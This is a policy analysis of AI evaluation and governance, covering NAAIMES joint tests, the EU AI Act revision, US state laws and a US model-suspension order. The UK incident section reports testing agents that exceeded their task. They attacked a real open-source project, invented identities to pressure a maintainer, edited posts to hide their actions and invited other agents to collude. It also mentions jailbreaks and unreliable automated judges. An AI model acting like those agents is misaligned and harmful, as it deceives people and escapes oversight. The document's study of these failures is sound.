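The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the closest thing in AI to an experimentalist regime. The government institutes it links have run joint tests, found mistakes in one another's work and written common guidance. Their dated reports make it possible to measure how long lessons took to spread. The members corrected their own testing methods within three to five months. They took 20 months to publish common guidance, and that guidance does not cover the kind of test that went badly wrong in Britain a few days later.

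### A technical forum without binding power

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was its first chair. Their mission statement describes a forum for technical experts, meant to produce a shared understanding of AI safety risks and encourage compatible practices. As a forum, it cannot order members to adopt a test, let alone developers to submit a model. The network therefore works on the first two stages of the revision cycle, detecting problems and comparing remedies, and leaves the rest to governments. It mostly compares ways of measuring models, a narrower task than comparing rules about what developers may release.

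At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members removed "safety" from its name and made the science of measurement their main focus. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

Experimentalists expect results to prompt a regime to revise its goals, but politics probably played a large part here. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by June 2025, when the commerce secretary gave it new instructions. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government says its participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian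 influence, but none of these aims came out of a joint test.

### Three scores for one model

The first exercise took place in October and November 2024, just before the San Francisco meeting. American, British and Singaporean testers ran Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on public sets of questions. They knew that some of the questions had become too easy to reveal much about a good model, but they wanted to find out whether three institutes testing the same model would get the same results.

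American, British and Singaporean teams got different scores when they tested the same model on a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4% for the United States, 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 89.9% for Singapore. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

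On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately chose different instructions. The British team scored the model at 73.3 and the Singaporean team at 77.5, both with basic instructions. The American team got 82.7 after letting the model reason first and spending more time improving the prompt. These scores measure slightly different things, since one tester may want to know how a model performs with ordinary instructions and another how well it can perform with expert help. But as with ARC-AGI-3, the setup could have determined whether the model passed, since only the American score would have met a pass mark of 80.

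The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test. The members concluded that they needed help from native speakers and should describe their methods before testing began.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The network acted on both conclusions in its second exercise, which it published on 10 February 2025, 82 days after the first. Institutes with native speakers translated or checked the questions. In a separate set of hacking tests, the members agreed on their prompts at the start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time in the review. This is a quick turnaround for ten governments and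 the best evidence in the network's record for the experimentalist view.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the language tests. Singapore's institute ran two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and French to Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The members had translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or private information, some were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and some were harmless. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgments.

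The safeguards held up slightly less well outside English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Responses like these are hard to grade, and the automated judge had trouble with subtle cases. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, report that the judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

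For the hacking tests, the British institute gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each task in Cybench, a public benchmark, and in an internal French benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks so the network could see whether a model hacks better in some languages than others.

The second exercise was more orderly than the first, but it included less duplicate testing. In 2024 three institutes ran the same test separately, and Singapore's error came to light because its score looked odd beside the other two. Had only Singapore run the test, its score of 89.9% would have seemed plausible. In 2025 Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them, each in one language. A common method makes results easier to compare, but if it has a flaw, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong answer. The laboratory groups that copied their leader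 too soon had a similar problem.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, dealt with agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, with two models acting as agents and two others as judges. The United Kingdom led the other, on hacking. This time, the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

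The members again built on their previous results. The second exercise had shown that automated judges need checking with different models and instructions. In the third, the members used two judges, and France tested an alternative set of instructions for them. South Korea varied the size of the model and the randomness of its answers. In the second exercise, the members had relied on a single run in each language and recommended repeated runs. In the third, the British institute supplied a statistical framework.

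Adan and colleagues report that the judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on which model was judging. An agent's work is harder to grade than a single answer, so this doesn't show that the judges had become worse since February. An agent asked to pay an invoice might pay the right amount but also send the customer's details to a stranger. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the exercise was run because a test that checks only the final answer can miss how the system got there.

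### Who gets to run the tests

Experimentalists count on local knowledge, and the network drew on it. For the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought in risks the other members might not have thought of. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools.

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did in each exercise. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Eight of the ten members ran a model at least once, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded run. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. The reports also do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role.

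The pattern matters for learning because a member that works only on other people's output cannot rerun a test it doubts. In the third exercise, the automated judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya's had no recorded part in running the models, so the people most likely to notice a bad judgment in these languages had the least control over the automated judges. The more obvious cause of the errors is that AI models were trained on less text in those languages, and Adan and colleagues do not claim that the lack of control caused them.

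### From exercises to guidance

After July 2025, the network shifted from publishing joint tests to publishing guidance. It had published three joint testing exercises in the eight months to July 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no others published by October 2026, 15 months later.

The network developed the guidance in three steps. At San Diego in December 2025, the members discussed which practices they already agreed on for automated evaluations, in which software scores a model's answers without a person judging each one. On 13 February 2026, they published a list of agreed practices and open questions. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should test whole AI systems, meaning products built on top of a model, as well as the models. But UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, wrote in its account of the consensus that the best way to do this was not yet scientifically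 settled. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), one of several posts by members on evaluation practice, addressed the question in July. After a meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first best practice document in late July 2026, 20 months after its founding.

The United States had considerable influence on the content, by its own account. On 30 January 2026 its standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to automated tests (NIST AI 800-2) and invited comments until the end of March. When the network published its consensus two weeks later, NIST said it reflected many American efforts, including this draft. NIST has an interest in saying so, and the members may have reached the same views from their own exercises. Starting from one government's text is a quick way to write common guidance, but it means that the other members correct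 one draft instead of comparing several.

The July document explains how to choose an existing test, set it up, adjust prompts and scoring fairly, record every setting and look for errors in the detailed results, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Much of this guidance addresses the problems found in the first two exercises.

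The document does not cover agents or red-team testing, in which people try to break through a model's safeguards. It also leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Nor does it explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. A government that wanted to know whether a new model could help a novice break into a hospital's computers would need several of the things the document omits.

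| Lesson | Found | First change in joint tests | Common guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences in settings change the score | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2026 |
| Automated judges make mistakes, especially in some languages | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| A test of an agent must check how it reached its result | July 2025 | No later exercise published by October 2026 | Outside the document's scope |

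### Careful pooling or late advice

One can read this record as careful work. The members published what they agreed on and listed what they did not. Automated tests are cheap enough for many companies and governments to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is aimed at outside evaluators, who need dependable methods. There is also a good reason to leave out agents. If automated judges disagree with people in up to 41% of cases, a common standard built on those judges would spread a bad method to every country that adopted it. Because training-compute thresholds lasted so long in AI rules, some people may prefer an acknowledged gap to a standard set too early.

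On the other reading, the network is documenting how to test two-year-old models. Members changed their own tests in response to its first lesson within 82 days, but the network took 20 months to publish that lesson as advice for anyone else. By then developers were selling agents that worked for hours without supervision. The network had tested agents a year before it published that advice, so it knew they were important. Twenty months also looks slow compared with the 15 months governments took after September 11 to agree on a port security code, although they worked through a decades-old UN agency and the network had to start from nothing.

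The first reading seems right about scoring, and the second about safety precautions. Nobody yet knows how to grade an agent reliably, and the network was wise not to claim that it did. But its members were running agents, and much of the advice they needed to do so safely required no new science. They could have agreed in 2025 that testers should watch an agent while it works and give it internet access only for a stated reason. The United Kingdom's institute reached those conclusions in the summer of 2026, after an accident.

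### A cyber test that reached real people

The British institute measures how well AI agents can hack by testing them on a cyber range, a simulated computer network with a piece of protected data to find. In late July 2026 it ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten runs and took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

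In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found and used what it had left. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

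The behavior began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it three days later, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But they caught it through general monitoring, because nobody had set up software to watch the agents as they worked.

The institute gave several causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also misbehaved when the task was solvable. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because testers assumed that a model trained to behave well would not need telling. The institute had also judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. That judgment was reasonable when the institute made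 it, but it stayed in force because nobody had set a date for reviewing it. This is a small example of the problem that experimentalists want scheduled reviews to solve.

Other testers had also had accidents. OpenAI had disclosed a security incident on 21 July, four days before the British agents began to misbehave, and tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the incidents had different causes but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. Four days is too short a time to blame anyone for missing a lesson, but it gives an idea of how fast testers would have to share lessons to prevent the next accident.

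The institute changed its practice quickly. It said it would build finer controls on internet access into its cyber ranges, watch evaluations in real time, and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also searched its records for similar behavior that nobody had noticed, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. This is perhaps the most useful finding for other testers, because adding a warning to the prompt would have been the easiest precaution.

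The institute addressed these lessons to "AISI and other evaluators" and published them openly. In its public summary, it names Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub as partners in the follow-up, along with METR, an independent evaluation group that it wanted to review the case. The summary does not mention NAAIMES, although the United Kingdom coordinates the network. In a fully experimentalist regime, the other nine members would have had to tell their peers whether they run agents with open internet access, who watches those agents, and whether they had adopted the British controls or found better ones. A technical forum can invite members to do this but cannot require it, so an institute that ignored the lessons would not have to explain why.

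### What the Paris Declaration would add

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 would fill some of these gaps. According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), it commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with technical standards and methods that keep pace with the models. It also includes the standard format for results and the sharing of incident information. Stanciuc adds that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms.

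The most important difference from NAAIMES is that developers are parties to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen their models do damage or try to, and they know things about those models that no institute can find out alone. Quick warnings could have helped in July, since the OpenAI incident and the British one were only days apart. The standard format could also be valuable if it includes the settings, because the first joint exercise showed that published scores of 89.9% and 96.4% may come from the same model.

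The lists of signatories differ slightly. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reproduces one from the Canadian prime minister's office, with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and four research and civil society organizations. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, and its list also includes Japan and the United Kingdom. The declaration is open to new signatories, which could account for the extra governments.

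The United States and China have not signed the declaration. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are missing from the Canadian list. The two lists together include at least four members of NAAIMES (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom), so the signatories only partly overlap with the network. If the signatories build their framework separately, evaluators may end up with two sets of common methods. The signatories could avoid this by asking NAAIMES to write the technical parts, since the declaration says the framework should build on existing ones.

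### How many of the five steps are present

Set against the five steps of the experimentalist model, the network does better on discussion and on comparing methods than on accountability.

| Step | In NAAIMES | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Broad discussion of a shared problem | Present | Developers, academics and civil society groups joined the founding meeting, though China is not a member |
| Open-ended common goals, with agreed measures of progress | Partial | The members share a mission, but it has no measure that would show whether they are getting closer to it |
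| Local freedom to try different approaches | Partial | Every institute may test as it likes, but in joint exercises a few institutes run most of the tests with common methods |
| Regular reporting and peer review | Partial | Three institutes examined one another's code in 2024, but members do not have to justify their practices to their peers |
| Periodic revision of goals and methods | Partial | Each exercise improved on the last, but the published exercises stopped in July 2025 |

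A small change might help most at the fourth step. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean teams met every week, shared their code with one another and found an error that none had noticed alone. This is much like peer review in the experimentalist sense. The members could do the same for containment by having two institutes inspect a third's set-up before it runs a dangerous test. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States already share far more sensitive intelligence with one another, which weakens the objection governments might raise that such set-ups are secret.

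The network has no penalty default. The United States sat out the third exercise, and five months later it hosted the network's meeting in San Diego. Expelling it would have made no sense, because the other members need American expertise and most of the leading developers are American. A member that contributes nothing faces no penalty and can still read whatever the others publish. This invites free-riding, although the United States contributed plenty on other occasions. Without a penalty, the network can help its members find a better test sooner, but it cannot hurry the last government to require one.

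## How fast binding AI rules have been written, copied and revised

If NAAIMES recommends a better test, only governments can require its use. Since 2021 they have made binding AI rules in three ways. The European Union wrote one law for 27 countries. Three US states passed separate laws that apply to much the same companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a single company an order that took effect the same evening.

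No global AI agency exists, so these cases are only indirect evidence about one. The EU comes closest, but its members can outvote one another and answer to a common court. A new global agency would probably have neither advantage, so it is unlikely to be faster at the stages where the EU was slow. The American states are more like a network, though Congress could overrule them. The Commerce Department's order shows how quickly one government can act against a company on its own territory, but not whether many governments would agree to act together.

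### One law for 27 countries

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force just over 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. ChatGPT was released 19 months after the proposal, and legislators responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026.

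The legislators expected some details to become outdated, so they let the Commission change them through delegated acts, without reopening the whole law. For example, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes binding in all 27 countries.

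This works much like tacit acceptance, except that a single government cannot opt out. The Commission can also add new measures of capability, or decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk. So the EU has something close to a quick procedure for new dangers, which the ozone treaty lacks.

Inference-time scaling had begun to undermine the EU AI Act's compute threshold before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. When the EU revised the Act in 2026, legislators explained their changes in 47 introductory paragraphs, which cover subjects from staff training to factory machinery but don't deal with the threshold.

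### A quick code and late standards

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They started on 30 September 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025. The work took just over nine months and ended ten weeks after the legal deadline, which left companies 23 days to read the final version before the duties applied.

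Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, so a company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Nine months is fast for a text with so many contributors, but they were mostly comparing drafts and had no results from countries that had tried different rules.

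The technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have taken much longer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, gives the dates. The Commission asked Europe's standards organizations for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The organizations missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are still in development.

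A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. Without them, every company has to work out for itself what the law means by, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points companies to the code, which does not give them the same presumption.

Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that supervise the Act. The deadline for each country to have at least one regulatory sandbox has moved from August 2026 to August 2027. The sandboxes are the Act's main tool for local trials, so the EU revised the Act before most of the trials that might have informed the revision.

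The EU's central decision therefore still depended on the slowest participants. It made the duties law for everyone at once, but companies and officials could not apply them properly until standards committees had worked out the details and 27 governments had arranged enforcement. A global agency that left these tasks to standards bodies and its members would probably face similar delays.

### The revision of 2026

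On 19 November 2025, before the Act fully applied, the Commission proposed to change it. Its main reasons, according to IPEX, an information exchange run by the EU's parliaments, were that standards were missing and national authorities were late. The European Parliament voted for amendments on 26 March 2026 and for the final text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law firm Garrigues reports in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* that the Council followed on 29 June.

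The revision took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. The approaching date probably helped negotiators agree. Without a deal, companies would have faced duties that hardly anyone was ready for, a situation similar to a penalty default.

The main change delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. December 2027 is more than six and a half years after the original proposal. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates, but the legislators made those dates fixed. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or amend the law a second time.

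### Learning, pressure or both

The official reasons for the revision are about learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the revision, states that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and those delays did occur.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note in The Regulatory Review that political commentators also saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had apparently pushed the EU to loosen its rules for large American companies. Groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared losing protections they had fought for. European industry wanted a delay too, and in July 2025 executives of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

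A delay fits both explanations, so the other changes are more informative. The revision bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms. Many of the companies affected are American, and it is hard to see why Washington would have asked for this, so its pressure doesn't explain the whole revision.

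Learning doesn't explain all of it either. Officials had usefully learned that the EU was not ready to apply the high-risk duties, but the duties had never taken effect, so nobody could know whether they would protect job applicants or patients. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the duties excessive and complains that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Somebody who thinks they are too weak could make the same complaint, because postponing the duties doesn't fix them.

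The duty to train staff is a better example of learning from experience, because it had applied since February 2025. The original law required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the revised law, they need only support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any particular level. Legislators cited stakeholders' experience and data on the burden for small firms, but no evidence on whether employees understood AI any better. The revision therefore took more account of the rule's burden than of its benefits.

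The ban on intimate images is the clearest case of a new problem leading to a new rule. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women and children. The Commission's November 2025 proposal had no such ban, but Parliament and the member states added one to the bill they were already negotiating. The ban has applied in all 27 EU countries since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal.

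The ban also covers systems designed for other purposes. A developer breaks the law if its product can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards against this. That is a fairly sophisticated rule to write in half a year, but the legislators were lucky to have a suitable bill open. Counting from the scandal also makes them look faster than they were, as it did the aviation regulators. In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, an app called DeepNude had already caused an outcry by undressing women in photographs.

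Both learning and pressure shaped the revision. The EU learned a lot about what it takes to implement the law, and something about one new harm. Pressure from industry and the US government probably made a delay more attractive than, for instance, spending more to finish the standards on time.

### Three states and one template

California's legislators first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which follows much of that advice. Since 1 January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or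 serious injury.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

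Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

The later laws had little experience to draw on. Hochul signed New York's law before California's took effect, so no developer had yet filed a report under California's law. Her announcement described New York's law as building on California's framework and creating a common benchmark. New York therefore copied California's text for consistency, not because of its results. New York's 72-hour deadline was already in the bill its legislature passed before California's SB 53 became law, so it was not a lesson from California either.

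Illinois legislators had slightly more evidence, because California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months and they could read the frameworks that developers had published. But California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 2027. Illinois is the first state to try annual audits, which California's legislators had approved two years earlier in SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it. The audits were therefore not a response to California's experience with SB 53.

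When laws spread this fast, an untested mistake can spread with them, as the research on antismoking laws suggested. The three states did learn something before they legislated, since California's bill improved after criticism and expert advice, at least in its chances of becoming law. States can learn valuable things from argument, but not whether a reporting deadline works.

Reports filed from January 2027 may not provide a useful natural experiment for comparing California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline, because the same few developers will file in both states. A company that has to report to New York by the third day has little reason to wait until the fifteenth to tell California, so the shorter deadline may become normal practice in both states. California would then receive reports sooner, but the two states' reports would no longer show the effect of the different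 deadlines.

Because the states regulate the same developers, they also avoid the holdout problem that a global network would have. A frontier developer with customers in California must comply with SB 53 even though Ohio has no such law.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The legislature would still have to pass any change, so the procedure is slower than the EU's delegated acts, but it at least makes the department responsible for noticing outdated definitions.

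The states may not get to finish their trials. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser mention that President Trump has issued an executive order intended to preempt state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them. If Congress did so in 2027, it would choose a national rule before Illinois had received its first audit, which is too early for the tournament Callander and Harstad proposed.

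### An order that took effect the same evening

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter required a license for any foreign national to use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

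The order came three days after the model's release, and Anthropic complied within hours. No treaty body or legislature has acted nearly as fast. A central authority can bind a frontier developer within days if the developer is in its territory and the model runs on servers that the developer controls. The order would have achieved much less if Anthropic had offered the model as a free download.

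The department acted quickly by using an existing power in a new way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on export control law, which lets officials privately inform a company that it needs a license. The department had not previously treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

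Governments had deliberately given the treaty bodies that moved quickly the authority to do so. It is unclear whether Congress had delegated such authority here. If a court decides that it hadn't, the next emergency order may take longer.

### What the withdrawal taught, and to whom

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

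Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. If it is right, though, the order removed one source of a capability that was still available from several others, including one that the department could not have shut down by writing to an American company. An hour of comparing models might have shown this. There is no public sign that, before choosing a remedy, the department compared alternatives such as asking Anthropic to block the technique while leaving the model online.

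Government officials describe a more careful process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute, had done that evaluation. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. The law does not require them to review letters of this kind.

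Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written soon after the withdrawal, points out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it did not follow from a formal test or an agreed threshold.

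While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

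According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back. These terms bind only Anthropic, and another developer with the same weakness would not have learned from the order what it had to fix.

The most useful result for other developers may come from the companies. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. They would score each jailbreak on four points:

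- how much it adds to what existing tools can do,
- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it,
- how easily an attacker could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point, because other models could do the same. A scale like this would let officials explain why they had withdrawn one model and not another, though it would have been more useful before the order than after it.

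The order also works as a threat. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the government's voluntary process. This is close to a penalty default, except that the order penalized a developer that had apparently cooperated. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the release testing the safeguards with the American and British governments. Developers have less reason to cooperate if doing so does not protect them from the penalty, and outside researchers may hesitate to report a weakness if the report could lead to a product being shut down.

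### Voluntary rules with short deadlines

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the voluntary process, under which developers may give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing but creates a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which a mandatory system would also need.

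*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the testing framework on time, about two months later. They did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. If developers may not share them, the British or Japanese institute could not rerun an American test, and NAAIMES would lose one of its few chances for real peer review.

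After the June withdrawal, it is also debatable how voluntary the process is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. That might improve compliance, but a secret rule is very hard for outsiders to correct.

In late September, six companies made further promises in the White House Accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point plan centered on internal controls and independent audits. The promises are "morally binding", meaning that no law obliges the companies to keep them.

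*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to settle standards for their controls and hold board reviews in January. The deadline for hiring auditors is about three months after the promise, whereas Illinois gives companies roughly a year and a half between the signing of its law and the start of mandatory audits. But hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit, and the companies with the December deadline will hire theirs before they have agreed on the standards to audit against.

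The developers are also planning a body of their own. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. Under the plan, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of offering them in the United States.

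By late September the plan had changed, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now intend to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The authority would certify auditors and set standards for tests and incident reports. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

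A body like this could revise a testing standard much faster than a legislature, since it would have few members and plenty of experts. But FINRA gets much of its force from the government. Most brokers have to belong to it by law, and a federal agency has to approve its rules. Without a similar arrangement, the AI authority could not bind a developer that stayed out, and nobody independent could reject a rule that mainly suited its founders.

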